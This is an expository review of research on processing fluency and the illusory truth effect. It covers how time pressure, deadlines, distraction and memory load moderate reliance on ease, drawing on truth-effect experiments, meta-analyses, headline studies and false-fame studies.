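# Time pressure, cognitive load and deliberation in judgments based on processing ease

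## Judging by ease of processing, and how its moderators are tested

Processing fluency, or ease for short, is the felt ease or difficulty of perceiving, understanding or recalling something. For example, a clearly printed sentence is easier to read than a smudged one, and an old friend's name is easier to recall than a new neighbour's. Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown that people use this feeling to judge things that may have little to do with it. In *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder list truth, fame, liking, frequency, fairness and the value of stocks among the judgments that ease can shift.

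Reliance on ease is how strongly a judgment shifts when ease of processing changes but the relevant content does not. A moderator is a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. The likely moderators of reliance on ease are how much time people have, what else occupies them, what instructions they work under, what they stand to gain, and how much they know. Much theory implies that hurried, distracted or indifferent people should rely on ease more, but the experiments only partly support this.

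### Repetition, clarity and retrieval

Researchers most often make statements easier to process by repeating them. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had people rate the truth of trivia statements over several sessions, and they rated statements repeated from earlier sessions as truer than new ones. This tendency is called the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect. In work by Begg and colleagues that Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe, participants believed earlier statements more than new ones even when they could not remember having seen them, so the effect does not depend on that memory.

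Perceptual clarity affects how easy a text is to read, even when the wording stays the same. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl, in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*, report that readers judged essays in legible handwriting more favorably than essays in poor handwriting. The advantage disappeared once experimenters told the readers that legibility was affecting how easy the essays felt. Clarity has a less reliable effect than repetition, though. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the results for visual contrast as mixed and the effect of repetition as very robust.

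Another kind of processing ease is ease of retrieval, the ease with which examples or arguments come to mind. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. People find it easy to recall six but hard to recall twelve. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, yet they rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. The ease-of-retrieval effect is this influence of ease on judgment, over and above the content of the examples. Unkelbach and Greifeneder note that the effect disappeared when the experimenters told participants that background music was making recall easy or difficult.

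Ease can still be a sensible basis for judgment. Greifeneder and colleagues point out that researchers deliberately build experiments in which ease misleads, because those cases reveal its influence. One of their examples is a famous study in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether more English words have the letter "r" in first or in third place. People chose first place, since words are easier to recall by their initial letter. That answer is wrong for "r" but right for most consonants, so someone who relied on ease across the alphabet would do fairly well. True statements also tend to feel easy, because several sources repeat them and they fit what one already knows.

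Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe judging by ease with a "lens model" taken from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Nobody can see truth or quality directly, so a judge infers it from cues such as ease and factual knowledge, giving each cue some weight. A cue's validity is how closely it is actually related to the property being judged. Ease biases a judgment when its weight does not match its validity. The direction in which people use ease can also change. In one of Unkelbach's experiments, feedback taught participants that hard-to-read statements tended to be true. Afterwards, they were more likely to call new statements true than repeated ones, the reverse of the usual truth effect.

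### Why a deadline should matter, and why it might not

The expectation that hurried people rely more on ease comes from dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, effortless thinking from slow, effortful thinking. One well-established example is the heuristic-systematic model, which Shelly Chaiken and colleagues developed to explain persuasion. Systematic processing means judging by examining the relevant information and retrieving knowledge. For example, a reader who meets a claim about how long elephants are pregnant asks what she knows about elephants, whether the figure is plausible, and how the person making the claim would know. Heuristic processing means judging from a few easily available cues, such as the speaker's likeability. Both can contribute to the same judgment, in proportions that vary along a continuum.

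Systematic processing requires capacity and motivation, while heuristic processing requires little of either. Ease is a readily available cue because it arises from reading itself, whereas people must retrieve knowledge of the subject from memory, which on this view takes time and effort. When time, capacity or motivation is lacking, judgments should therefore depend less on knowledge and more on ease, and the truth effect should grow.

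Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement In and Out of a Deep Processing Context*, derive a more specific prediction from dual-process theories. If careful thinking requires both capacity and motivation, lacking either should make people rely on ease of processing. Motivated but distracted people should then show about the same truth effect as unmotivated people, and only those with both capacity and motivation should show a smaller one.

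Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, offer a different account, in which a statement calls up references in memory, meaning whatever the person has stored about the things it mentions. The more references there are and the better they fit together, the more likely people are to judge the statement true. *The illusory certainty* gives the example of the claim that the California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey. Someone who has no idea whether this is true may still know that California has large birds of prey and that condors are big, and these facts support one another. If the claim were about a sparrow hawk instead, the references would no longer fit together. On this account, repetition makes a statement seem truer because the first encounter links its parts in memory, so its references are better connected at the next one.

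Three of Unkelbach and Rom's five experiments showed that both the number of references and their coherence influenced judged truth. In a fourth, people also gave more credence to new statements if these shared references with earlier ones. This result counts against the view that only repetition of a whole sentence matters. However, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* discusses research in which familiar elements did not make a statement seem truer if it combined them in a way that conflicted with the earlier version.

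The heuristic-systematic model and the referential theory differ on how deadlines should affect the truth effect. In the heuristic-systematic model, ease is a fast cue and knowledge comes from a slow search, so a deadline can cut the search short and leave people to judge by ease. In the referential theory, repetition and knowledge act through the same associative process, so a deadline need not change the truth effect. Short deadlines have in fact failed to enlarge it. The disagreement depends on whether people really retrieve knowledge slowly, which experimenters can test separately. If they do, hurried people should also get worse at telling true statements from false ones on subjects they know. Even in the referential theory, memory load differs from a deadline, because a second task that occupies working memory could interfere with calling up the references at all.

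The processing-ease account and the referential theory overlap. Well-connected references also make a statement easier to process, and *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* uses the referential theory to explain why repetition raises ease. If deadlines don't change the truth effect, that undermines the assumption that judging by ease is quick and using knowledge is slow, but ease may still contribute to the effect.

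### Inside a truth-effect experiment

The standard experiment has two phases. In the exposure phase, participants encounter some statements, usually under a pretext. In the judgment phase, minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a list that mixes repeated statements with new ones.

The first experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues illustrates the usual procedure. They pretested trivia statements and kept those on which people had no firm opinion, with average ratings between 3 and 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). A true statement also had to seem no more plausible than its false version. For example, people had to find it about as believable that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed as that they sleep with their eyes open. In the exposure phase, 113 students listened to 30 taped statements, one every ten seconds, and rated how interesting each was.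 The first four were for practice. Rating interest kept the students' attention on the statements without asking them to judge whether they were true. In the judgment phase, they read 20 statements, half from the tape and half new, and rated the truth of each. Different participants heard different lists, so the content of particular statements could not explain the result. Repeated statements received an average truth rating of 5.73 and new ones 4.28, and this difference of 1.45 points is the truth effect.

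Most experiments find a smaller effect. A meta-analysis of 51 studies, cited in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, found average effects of 0.39 and 0.50 standard deviations, depending on how the effect was measured. The larger figure is for the usual comparison of repeated with new statements, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, have since pooled the raw data of 59 studies, with 12,249 participants and 808,231 trials. They found that the effect varies substantially from person to person and that the delay between the phases moderates it.

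Mixing old and new statements in the judgment phase matters because people notice ease of processing mainly when it differs between statements. Dechêne and colleagues had some participants judge lists of only repeated or only new statements. Unkelbach and Greifeneder report that the truth effect appeared only when the lists were mixed.

A condition such as distraction can have different effects during exposure and during judgment. People who carry out a second task during exposure take in the statements less thoroughly, and a statement may later seem familiar without their recalling where they met it. Someone who does recall that it was on the tape can set the familiarity aside. Distraction at exposure can therefore enlarge the truth effect by damaging memory, and Begg and colleagues found such an enlargement in 1992. Garcia-Marques and colleagues object that this bears only indirectly on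 how people judge, because Begg's participants could still think hard while judging and only had less memory to draw on. In their own experiment they therefore applied the load in the judgment phase. Half of the participants kept a string of eight characters in mind while they rated the statements, and the other half wrote it down beforehand.

People who set up a judgment task usually control only the judgment phase. A time limit or a bonus affects people while they judge, but the repetition that made a claim familiar may have happened weeks earlier and somewhere else. In that case, experiments that distract people during exposure are the wrong guide. When ease comes from clarity or retrieval, it arises during the judgment itself, so a noisy room may change both how easy a text feels and how much that feeling influences the judgment.

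### A difference between two differences

Testing a moderator takes four averages. If the candidate is time pressure, the experimenter needs the judgments of repeated and of new statements from people under pressure, and the same pair from people without it. The quantity of interest is

(repeated − new, under pressure) − (repeated − new, without pressure).

Statisticians call this an interaction. It is positive if pressure enlarges the truth effect, negative if pressure shrinks it, and zero if pressure doesn't change its size.

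An invented example shows why all four averages are necessary. Two groups judge 40 repeated and 40 new statements as true or false, one group at leisure and the other against a deadline. These are the average numbers of "true" answers per person:

| | Repeated statements | New statements | Truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 24 of 40 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 points |
| Deadline | 28 of 40 (70%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 points |

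In this example, the deadline raised the share of "true" responses by 10 points for both repeated statements (from 60 to 70 percent) and new ones (from 50 to 60 percent). The truth effect was therefore 10 points with or without the deadline, and the difference between the differences was 10 − 10 = 0. Someone who looked only at the repeated statements would wrongly conclude that hurry makes people fall for repetition. The deadline made people readier to say "true" to anything, perhaps because agreeing is quicker than thinking of an objection. That may be a problem, but it does not come from reliance on ease, and measures against repetition would not fix it. If the new statements had stayed at 50 percent, the truth effect under the deadline would have been 20 points and the difference between the differences 10.

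Differences between percentages are hard to interpret near the ends of the scale. If the deadline had raised the share of new statements judged true to 92 percent, the share for repeated ones could have been at most eight points higher, and the truth effect would have shrunk regardless of how people made their judgments. The range is also limited for statements that nearly everyone rejects. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) concluded from a simulation and an experiment that repetition increases belief even in obviously true or false statements, contrary to the common view.

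The other difficulty is noise. With two groups of equal size and similar spread, the difference between their truth effects has twice the standard error of the average truth effect across everyone. If pressure changes the effect by half its average size, which would be a large change, detecting that change takes about sixteen times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. An experiment large enough to show that repetition matters can therefore be far too small to show whether a deadline changes how much it matters. "No significant interaction" in such an experiment is only weak evidence that the deadline makes no difference.

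### Two ways for ease to gain influence

Suppose that ease does turn out to count for more under some condition. There are two ways for this to come about, and the lens model makes them easy to write down, if one assumes that the cues simply add up:

judgment = (weight of ease × ease) + (weight of content × content).

People may give ease more weight because they trust the feeling more. Or they may give content less weight because they read less closely or retrieve less of what they know, so their judgments depend on ease in cases where they used to depend on content.

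In another example with invented numbers, answer A is better than answer B by 2 units of content, and B is easier to read by 1.5 units of ease. If both weights are 1, A wins by 2 to 1.5. B wins if the weight of ease rises to 1.5 (2.25 to 2), or if it stays at 1 and the weight of content falls to 0.7 (1.5 to 1.4). Making the answers equally easy to read would restore A's lead in either case. But judges who give content too little weight would still judge poorly, and they might do little more than guess when A is only slightly better. They need time, knowledge or a reason to care, which better formatting doesn't provide.

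Experimenters can tell whether pressure makes people rely more on ease or less on content if they include statements about which people know something. The gap between judgments of repeated and new statements reflects the influence of ease, and the gap between judgments of factually true and false statements reflects the influence of content. If pressure widens the first gap and leaves the second unchanged, ease has probably gained weight. If the second gap narrows, content has lost weight. Many experiments cannot detect this loss because they use only obscure trivia, about which participants have no relevant knowledge.

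Ratings and forced choices can also give different results for the same condition. On a rating scale with additive cues, giving content less weight does not change the truth effect, because content is the same for repeated and new statements and cancels when their ratings are subtracted. In a forced choice, it can enlarge the effect, because a small difference in ease can decide the answer when content no longer does. If hurried people feel less difference in ease between repeated and new statements but give ease more weight, the truth effect can remain its usual size.

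In preference annotation, people choose the better of two or more AI responses to supply training or evaluation data. The responses differ in both content and ease of reading, so working conditions can lead annotators to give more weight to ease or less to content. Either change will make the data favour smooth text over correct text. The data may also carry a typicality bias, a preference for more typical text among responses of equal quality.

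## Setting a deadline: what time pressure does to reliance on ease

In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) expected people to rely more on ease when judging truth under time pressure. They based this prediction on the heuristic-systematic model because the referential theory had not yet appeared when they began. In all three of their experiments at the University of Mannheim, repetition made statements seem truer, but a deadline never enlarged this effect.

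### Three experiments with short deadlines

The first experiment had 70 participants and used trivia that hardly anyone knows, such as the claim that a wombat takes 14 days to digest a meal. In the exposure phase, participants read 80 statements and, as a pretext, guessed whether a man or a woman had come up with each one. After five minutes of unrelated work, they judged 40 of these statements and 40 new ones as true or false. Each statement stayed on the screen for three seconds before the answer options appeared. Then 36 participants had 650 milliseconds to press a key, while the other 34 had no limit and were asked to think carefully.

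Participants with a deadline answered in 346 milliseconds on average, compared with 2,327 for those without one. But the truth effect was practically the same in both groups (p = .84 for the interaction). The hurried participants called 62.2 percent of the repeated statements true and the unhurried ones 60.7 percent, so there was plenty of room for an increase.

With such obscure trivia, though, even the unhurried group had little knowledge to draw on and may have relied on ease too. Reading speed was another problem, because fast readers could decide within the three seconds and hurried participants could read faster to gain time.

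The second experiment, with 149 participants, dealt with both problems. Participants heard the statements through headphones, so everyone took them in at the same pace. Half of the statements were easy (more than 80 percent of answers in a pretest were correct) and half were difficult (less than 60 percent were correct). One group had 1,000 milliseconds to answer after the recording ended. The other group had to wait 1,000 milliseconds and could then take as long as they liked. Nadarevic and colleagues chose the sample size to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a fairly small change in the truth effect.

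Again, the deadline did not change people's reliance on ease, but it did make them more likely to call any statement true. They called 56 percent of all statements true under time pressure and 52 percent without it. This pattern matches the invented example in the previous section, but it did not appear in the other two experiments, so hurrying people may not reliably produce it.

The truth effect appeared for both easy and difficult statements, though it was smaller for easy ones, and the deadline did not change it for either. Surprisingly, people with one second to answer told true easy statements from false ones as well as people with unlimited time did. This counts against the idea that people retrieve knowledge slowly.

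In their preregistered third experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues tried to create ideal conditions for finding an effect. A single deadline can be too short for some people and too long for others, so they gave each participant an individual one. Participants first judged 20 statements at their own pace. The computer then set a limit that the participant would have missed on 80 percent of those trials. These limits averaged 783 milliseconds. Everyone also read a text about the importance of judging accurately and expected feedback on their performance.

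This time the repeated statements were reworded so that participants could not recognise them from the opening and answer early. Some also had a detail changed. For example, participants who had read that Isaac Newton discovered gravity later heard that Galileo did. Participants judged these altered statements no truer than new ones, which suggests that they listened to the end. The pandemic closed the laboratory when the experiment had 98 of its planned 148 participants. The result was the same as before for both easy and difficult statements, and excluding eight people who had missed very simple control questions did not change it.

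| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 149 | 98 |
| Deadline | 650 ms | 1,000 ms | individual, 783 ms on average |
| Repeated statements judged true | 61% | 57% | 59% |
| New statements judged true | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Truth effect | 10 points | 5 points | 11 points |
| Interaction with deadline | p = .84 | p = .49 | p = .17 |
| Bayes factor against an increase | 3.5 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

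Non-significant interactions are weak evidence that deadlines have no effect, so the last row adds Bayes factors, which compare two hypotheses by how probable each makes the data. In the three experiments combined, the data were about 16 times more probable if deadlines do not affect the truth effect than if they increase it. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 94 percent confident that there is no effect.

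That figure depends on the sizes of increase the hypothesis allowed. These ranged widely and included large ones, so the data are strong evidence against a large increase but much weaker evidence against a tiny one. The comparison also left out the possibility that deadlines shrink the effect. When Nadarevic and colleagues averaged their experiments, the truth effect was 0.45 standard deviations with time pressure (95 percent interval 0.29 to 0.61) and 0.54 without (0.38 to 0.70). This difference is in the opposite direction from the prediction but could easily be due to chance (p = .58), and a small change in either direction remains possible.

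### Does hurry weaken the feeling of ease?

People usually judge repeated statements faster than new ones, and psychologists often take this time saving as a sign that the repeated statements were easier to process. Nadarevic and colleagues noticed that the saving shrank under pressure. These are the average response times in milliseconds:

| | No deadline: repeated / new | Saving | Deadline: repeated / new | Saving |
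|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 2,030 / 2,624 | 594 | 324 / 369 | 45 |
| Experiment 2 | 1,306 / 1,433 | 127 | 397 / 452 | 55 |
| Experiment 3 | 2,050 / 2,362 | 312 | 366 / 390 | 24 |

Perhaps hurried people gave ease more weight but felt smaller differences in it, and the two changes cancelled out, as the previous section suggested they could. This would reconcile the result with the heuristic-systematic model's prediction, and would also explain why the truth effect was, if anything, slightly smaller under pressure.

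The response times are weak evidence that a deadline weakens the feeling of ease. When every answer must come in less than a second, differences in milliseconds between answers have to shrink, whatever people feel. As a share of the time taken for new statements, the saving fell from 23 to 12 percent in the first experiment and from 13 to 6 percent in the third, but it rose from 9 to 12 percent in the second. (The unhurried group in that experiment may have decided during the compulsory wait, which the response times leave out.) Experimenters would have to measure the feeling separately, for instance by asking people how easy each statement felt. The explanation also requires a weaker feeling and a greater reliance on it to cancel each other out in three experiments with three different deadlines. It is simpler to suppose that neither changed much.

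People's use of knowledge did not change under a deadline, which also fits the referential theory better. In the third experiment, people even answered easy statements faster than difficult ones, both with a deadline (363 against 393 milliseconds) and without one (2,147 against 2,264). A slow search for knowledge should have had the opposite effect.

However, the clock started only after people had read or heard the statement. In the second experiment, the recordings lasted about four seconds and the hurried group answered 424 milliseconds after they ended, so people must have done much of the judging while they were still listening. These deadlines cut off second thoughts but still let people take in the statement and be reminded of what they knew about it.

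### What the other truth-effect studies add

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Steeven Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers far more data, combining 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Many studies contributed several results, and results from the same study tend to be similar. Ye and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error, differences within studies and differences between studies.

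They also found larger truth effects in small studies than in large ones, which happens when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. To correct for this, they used a regression of each result on its squared standard error to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. The corrected truth effect was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Many articles omitted statistics needed for the calculation, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they filled the gaps.

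The meta-analysis compared studies by how long participants could see or hear each statement in the judgment phase. The truth effect was 0.42 when they had five seconds or less, 0.27 when they had more than five seconds, and 0.37 when they set their own pace. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This agrees with the Mannheim experiments, but it adds less to them than the number of participants suggests. Studies that show statements briefly may also differ in their topics, their participants or the delay between the phases. The analysis adjusted for the differences that Ye and colleagues had recorded, and no adjustment can remove those that they hadn't. Random assignment takes care of both kinds, because chance alone decides who gets the deadline. (In the first two Mannheim experiments the unhurried group also received instructions to think carefully, but that should have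 made a difference easier to find.)

The categories are also crude. "Five seconds or less" refers to how long a statement was available, and it groups comfortable conditions with severe ones, since five seconds may be ample for a sentence of eight words. Where an article gave no time, Ye and colleagues assumed that participants set their own pace. The number of results in the shortest category also differs between sections of the paper, with 29 in the results and 43 in the methods. The estimate for that category is imprecise, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.64. The truth effect in studies with short presentation times could be half as large as the average or well over one and a half times as large, and this comparison would not reveal it.

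### Judgments that do change under a deadline

Deadlines affect at least one mental shortcut, the recognition heuristic, which Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed in 2002. Someone who is asked which of two cities is larger, and has heard of only one, picks the one they have heard of. *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions* notes that this works well when recognition correlates with the quantity being judged, as it does for city sizes and the heights of mountains. The heuristic also saves effort because the judge, as Hilbig, Scholl and Pohl (2010) describe it in *Think or blink*, relies on a single cue and ignores everything else.

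Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2012), in *A matter of time*, gave one group 2,000 milliseconds for each comparison of this kind and another group no limit. The hurried group used the recognition heuristic more often and relied less on further knowledge. Dual-process theories predict the same pattern for ease, which is closely related to recognition because familiar names are also easier to process.

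Researchers have long disputed how far people ignore what else they know. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes a consensus that the heuristic accounts for some people's behaviour in some circumstances, especially when a task gives them a reason to save effort. A deadline gives them such a reason.

The other standard example is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For instance, people may accept the argument that all mammals breathe air and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, because birds also breathe air and are not mammals. Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that people who had to answer within ten seconds showed more belief bias and gave fewer logically correct answers than people without a time limit.

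These deadlines of ten seconds and two seconds are both longer than any in the Mannheim experiments, so the truth effect can't have failed to grow simply because the pressure was too mild.

### Headlines under time pressure

News headlines are closer to everyday judgments than wombats are, and researchers have studied them with a method that separates two kinds of error. A hurried reader may get worse at telling true headlines from false ones, or may just become readier to believe, or to doubt, all of them. Signal detection theory calls the first quantity discrimination and the second response bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* gives the usual formulas:

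d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of true headlines that a person judges true, and FA (false alarms) is the share of false headlines that the person judges true. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to judge any headline true.

Suppose one reader accepts 69 percent of true headlines and 31 percent of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1 and a c of 0. A second reader accepts 84 percent of the true headlines and 50 percent of the false ones, so her d′ is also about 1, but her c is −0.5. She believes more false headlines because she is more willing to accept headlines in general, even though she is just as good as the first reader at telling true ones from false ones.

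Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, showed 760 Americans 16 true and 16 false headlines in the format of a Facebook post. Participants earned five pence for each correct judgment. Half of them had six seconds per headline and lost the bonus for any headline they didn't judge in time. This limit was only slightly below the median time of 6.9 seconds in a pilot study without a limit.

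Accuracy fell from 72.7 to 69.6 percent under time pressure. The loss came from discrimination, which fell from 1.44 to 1.17 in the statistical model, while response bias hardly changed. This differs from the Mannheim result for easy statements, where hurried people discriminated as well as unhurried people.

Participants also reported whether they had come across each headline before. Familiar headlines seemed much truer, and this pull was slightly weaker under pressure. For a typical participant, the coefficients that Sultan and colleagues report imply roughly these shares of headlines judged true:

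| | No limit | Six-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| True, unfamiliar | 63% | 60% |
| False, unfamiliar | 13% | 18% |
| True, familiar | 95% | 93% |
| False, familiar | 72% | 70% |

Familiarity has a very large effect on how people judge false headlines, and the time limit has a small one. The limit reduces accuracy among unfamiliar headlines, where people reject fewer false ones and accept fewer true ones. It does not make people more likely to be misled by familiarity.

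The familiarity results call for some caution because Sultan and colleagues did not control which headlines people had seen before. They asked about familiarity after the judgment of truth, and someone who has just called a headline true may be more inclined to remember seeing it. Still, the change is in the same direction as the slightly smaller truth effect under time pressure in Mannheim. Time pressure seems to reduce the influence of familiarity a little, if it has any effect.

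Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) studied time pressure outside the laboratory in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. For two weeks, 110 students received three fresh news items a day on their phones. A language model had reworded some items without changing their meaning and inserted misinformation into others. About half the time, at random, the item disappeared after seven seconds. Students could then take as long as they wanted to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

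The time limit raised ratings of false news by 0.22 points and barely changed ratings of true news, so the gap between the two shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 to 0.82 points. It shrank even though the limit applied only to reading and the students had unlimited time to think afterwards. Without the limit, the item stayed on the screen next to the questions, so the students could reread it while they decided. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of hurried reading from the effect of judging from memory.

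Sultan and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Bago, Rand and Pennycook that also found poorer judgments of headlines under a seven-second limit, but its participants had to do a memory task at the same time.

All of these studies concern familiarity or content. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* directly tests ease of retrieval. Participants came up with two or six reasons about a headline before rating its credibility, with or without time pressure. Those under pressure found it harder to think of six reasons, as intended. But neither the number of reasons nor the time limit changed the ratings, and the two did not interact (p = .56). Because there was no ease-of-retrieval effect even without a deadline, the experiment cannot show how time pressure changes such an effect when there is one.

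### Why the results might differ

The effect of a deadline may depend on the type of cue. Recognising a city is close to all-or-nothing, since one name is known and the other isn't, which settles the question at once. The ease of a repeated sentence is a matter of degree. A deadline might make people rely more on a clear cue like recognition without making them rely more on a faint one like ease. Sultan and colleagues mention work by Thorsten Pachur and Ralph Hertwig that supports the first part of this idea. People retrieve the name of a city from memory very quickly, and recognition influenced their choices more under time pressure. A headline with a picture and a source takes longer to recognise than a city name. But slow recognition can't explain why the truth effect failed to grow in the Mannheim study, because the statements were short and people had heard or read them in full before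 the clock started.

How hard it is to find other information explains more of the results. To judge a city's size by more than whether they recognise its name, people have to recall further facts one after another, such as whether it has an airport or a famous football club. To check the argument about whales, they have to work through its logic. A deadline interrupts both processes and leaves people with their quick answer. Hearing a simple statement about a familiar subject, however, is usually enough to bring the relevant knowledge to mind.

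Nadarevic and colleagues discuss Tilmann Betsch and Andreas Glöckner's 2010 prediction that time pressure should make people use fewer cues only if the cues take effort to find. If all the cues are in plain view, people can combine them quickly, so a deadline should make little difference.

The headline studies fit this prediction reasonably well. In Sultan and colleagues' study, the six-second limit ran while people were still reading, and in Shevchenko and colleagues' study, the text disappeared after seven seconds. People needed time to take in the content in both studies, and discrimination got worse. In Mannheim, where people had all the content before the clock started, discrimination held up. The studies also differ in many other ways, including the complexity of the material and the nationality of the participants. A proper test would vary how much effort it takes to find information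 within one experiment, for instance by showing a statement's source to some people and hiding it behind a click for others.

The recognition experiments also differed from the truth-effect and headline experiments in asking people to choose between two items rather than judge one. As the previous section showed, a loss of content can lead people to choose between two items by ease, whereas with single statements it mainly makes discrimination poorer. A deadline could therefore be harmless in Mannheim but harmful when people choose between two answers. No experiment described here has tested this by giving people pairs of statements, one repeated and one new, under a deadline.

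### From milliseconds to minutes

A three-minute limit for comparing two long texts is 180 times as long as the one-second deadline in Mannheim, but it may be stricter, because strictness depends on how long people would take without a limit. Three minutes can be too short to read both texts, let alone check a claim in either. People may then skim, which gives an advantage to a text that is easy to skim. The Mannheim experiments could not detect this advantage, because everyone there took in the whole statement and had nothing to look up. Nadarevic and colleagues warn that they tested only very short limits on single judgments, and that other kinds of time pressure may have other effects.

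A time limit on a whole task can also make judgments worse even when most people have time to spare. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded* reports an experiment with Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. Participants had ten minutes, twenty minutes or as long as they liked. Twenty minutes was comfortable for most of them, yet accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower than without a limit, and confidence was also lower. Cutting the limit from twenty minutes to ten made less difference than introducing the twenty-minute limit. The matrices involve no contrast between easy and difficult wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants relied more on ease.

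Response times can be a misleading guide to how long a deadline should be. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, participants drew conclusions about causes and effects under deadlines of different lengths. They were less accurate under shorter deadlines. But under any given deadline, the slowest answers were the least accurate, perhaps because the pressure mounts as time runs out, or because people spend longer on questions they find hard. An organiser who saw only the response times would conclude that quick answers are better and shorten the deadline, which would make the answers worse.

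## Distraction, memory load and fatigue

A person with plenty of time to make a judgment may still be distracted by a conversation across the room or be trying to remember a phone number. Cognitive load is the demand that a second task places on attention or working memory. Dual-process theories predict that load, like time pressure, makes people rely more on processing ease. Load during the exposure phase has to be considered separately from load during the judgment, because it can change later judgments just by affecting memory.

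### Distraction and false fame

In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) had students read names aloud from a screen, some of famous people and some of unknown ones like Sebastian Weisdorf. The students later saw these names mixed with new ones and judged which were famous. Most students would have heard of the famous people, such as Christopher Wren, without being able to say what those people had done, so they had to judge largely by how familiar a name felt.

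In the first experiment, half of the 64 students listened to a stream of digits while they read, and pressed a key whenever they heard three odd numbers in a row. This distraction impaired their memory of the list. On a later recognition test, the undistracted students recognized 65 percent of the names they had read and wrongly picked 4 percent of the new ones, compared with 43 and 13 percent for the distracted students. But distraction did not change how famous the names seemed. Both groups called 25 percent of the unknown names famous if they had read them before, and only 13 or 14 percent if they hadn't.

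In the second experiment, with 40 students, the list contained only unknown names, and the students learned this before they judged fame. Anyone who remembered reading a name could therefore be certain that it was not famous, while the familiarity of the name still suggested that it was. The third experiment, with 32 students, was similar, but the digits now came during the fame judgments instead of during reading. These are the shares of unknown names that students called famous:

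| | New names | Names read earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, full attention | 31% | 19% | −12 points |
| Experiment 2, distracted while reading | 17% | 27% | +10 points |
| Experiment 3, full attention | 18% | 13% | −5 points |
| Experiment 3, distracted while judging | 14% | 28% | +14 points |

Having read a name made students less likely to call it famous when they were paying full attention, because they often remembered where they had seen it. When they were distracted, having read the name made them more likely to call it famous.

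Familiarity had the same influence on students whether or not they were distracted, but distracted students had fewer memories with which to correct it. Jacoby and colleagues estimated how often students in the second experiment called a name famous when they did not recognise it from the list. For undistracted students, the estimates were 31 percent for new names and 51 percent for old ones. For distracted students, they were 19 and 39 percent. The difference between old and new names, which reflects the influence of familiarity, was therefore 20 points in both groups. The distracted students may have known they were less able to correct for familiarity, since they called fewer names famous overall, including names that really were famous.

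The third experiment shows that distraction during judgment can also prevent people from remembering. The researchers used recognition rates from the second experiment to estimate that familiarity added 17 points with full attention and 14 with distraction, so distraction again did not increase familiarity's influence.

However, they had to exclude 11 students, over a third of those they had tested under distraction, for missing more than a quarter of the digit targets. The excluded students judged names much as undistracted students did. Larry Jacoby tried the task himself and could not do it, because he couldn't stop trying to recognise the names. The result therefore holds for people who let the second task interfere with their judgments, but others may neglect it instead.

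A delay can have the same effect as distraction. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Jacoby, Brown and colleagues report that people mistook unknown names for famous ones a day after reading them, but not immediately afterwards.

### Separating recollection from familiarity

In 1992, Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci applied the same reasoning to judgments of truth. They used process dissociation, a method Jacoby had published the year before. It estimates the separate contributions of recollection and familiarity by comparing a condition in which both lead to the same answer with one in which they lead to opposite answers.

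Suppose people hear statements from two sources and learn that one is truthful and the other is not. If they remember that a statement came from the truthful source, they call it true, and if they remember that it came from the other source, they call it false. If they don't remember the source, they may still call the statement true because it feels familiar. Let R be the probability that they remember the source, and F the probability that they call a statement true when they don't. Then

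share judged true, truthful source = R + (1 − R) × F

share judged true, untruthful source = (1 − R) × F

Subtracting the second share from the first gives R, and dividing the second by 1 − R gives F.

In an invented example, attentive listeners accept 80 percent of the statements from the truthful source and 30 percent of those from the untruthful one. R is then 0.5, and F is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Distracted listeners accept 68 and 48 percent, so R is 0.2, but F is still 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. If both groups accept 45 percent of new statements, the attentive listeners accept the untruthful source's statements less often than new ones, while the distracted listeners accept them slightly more often, even though F is the same for both groups.

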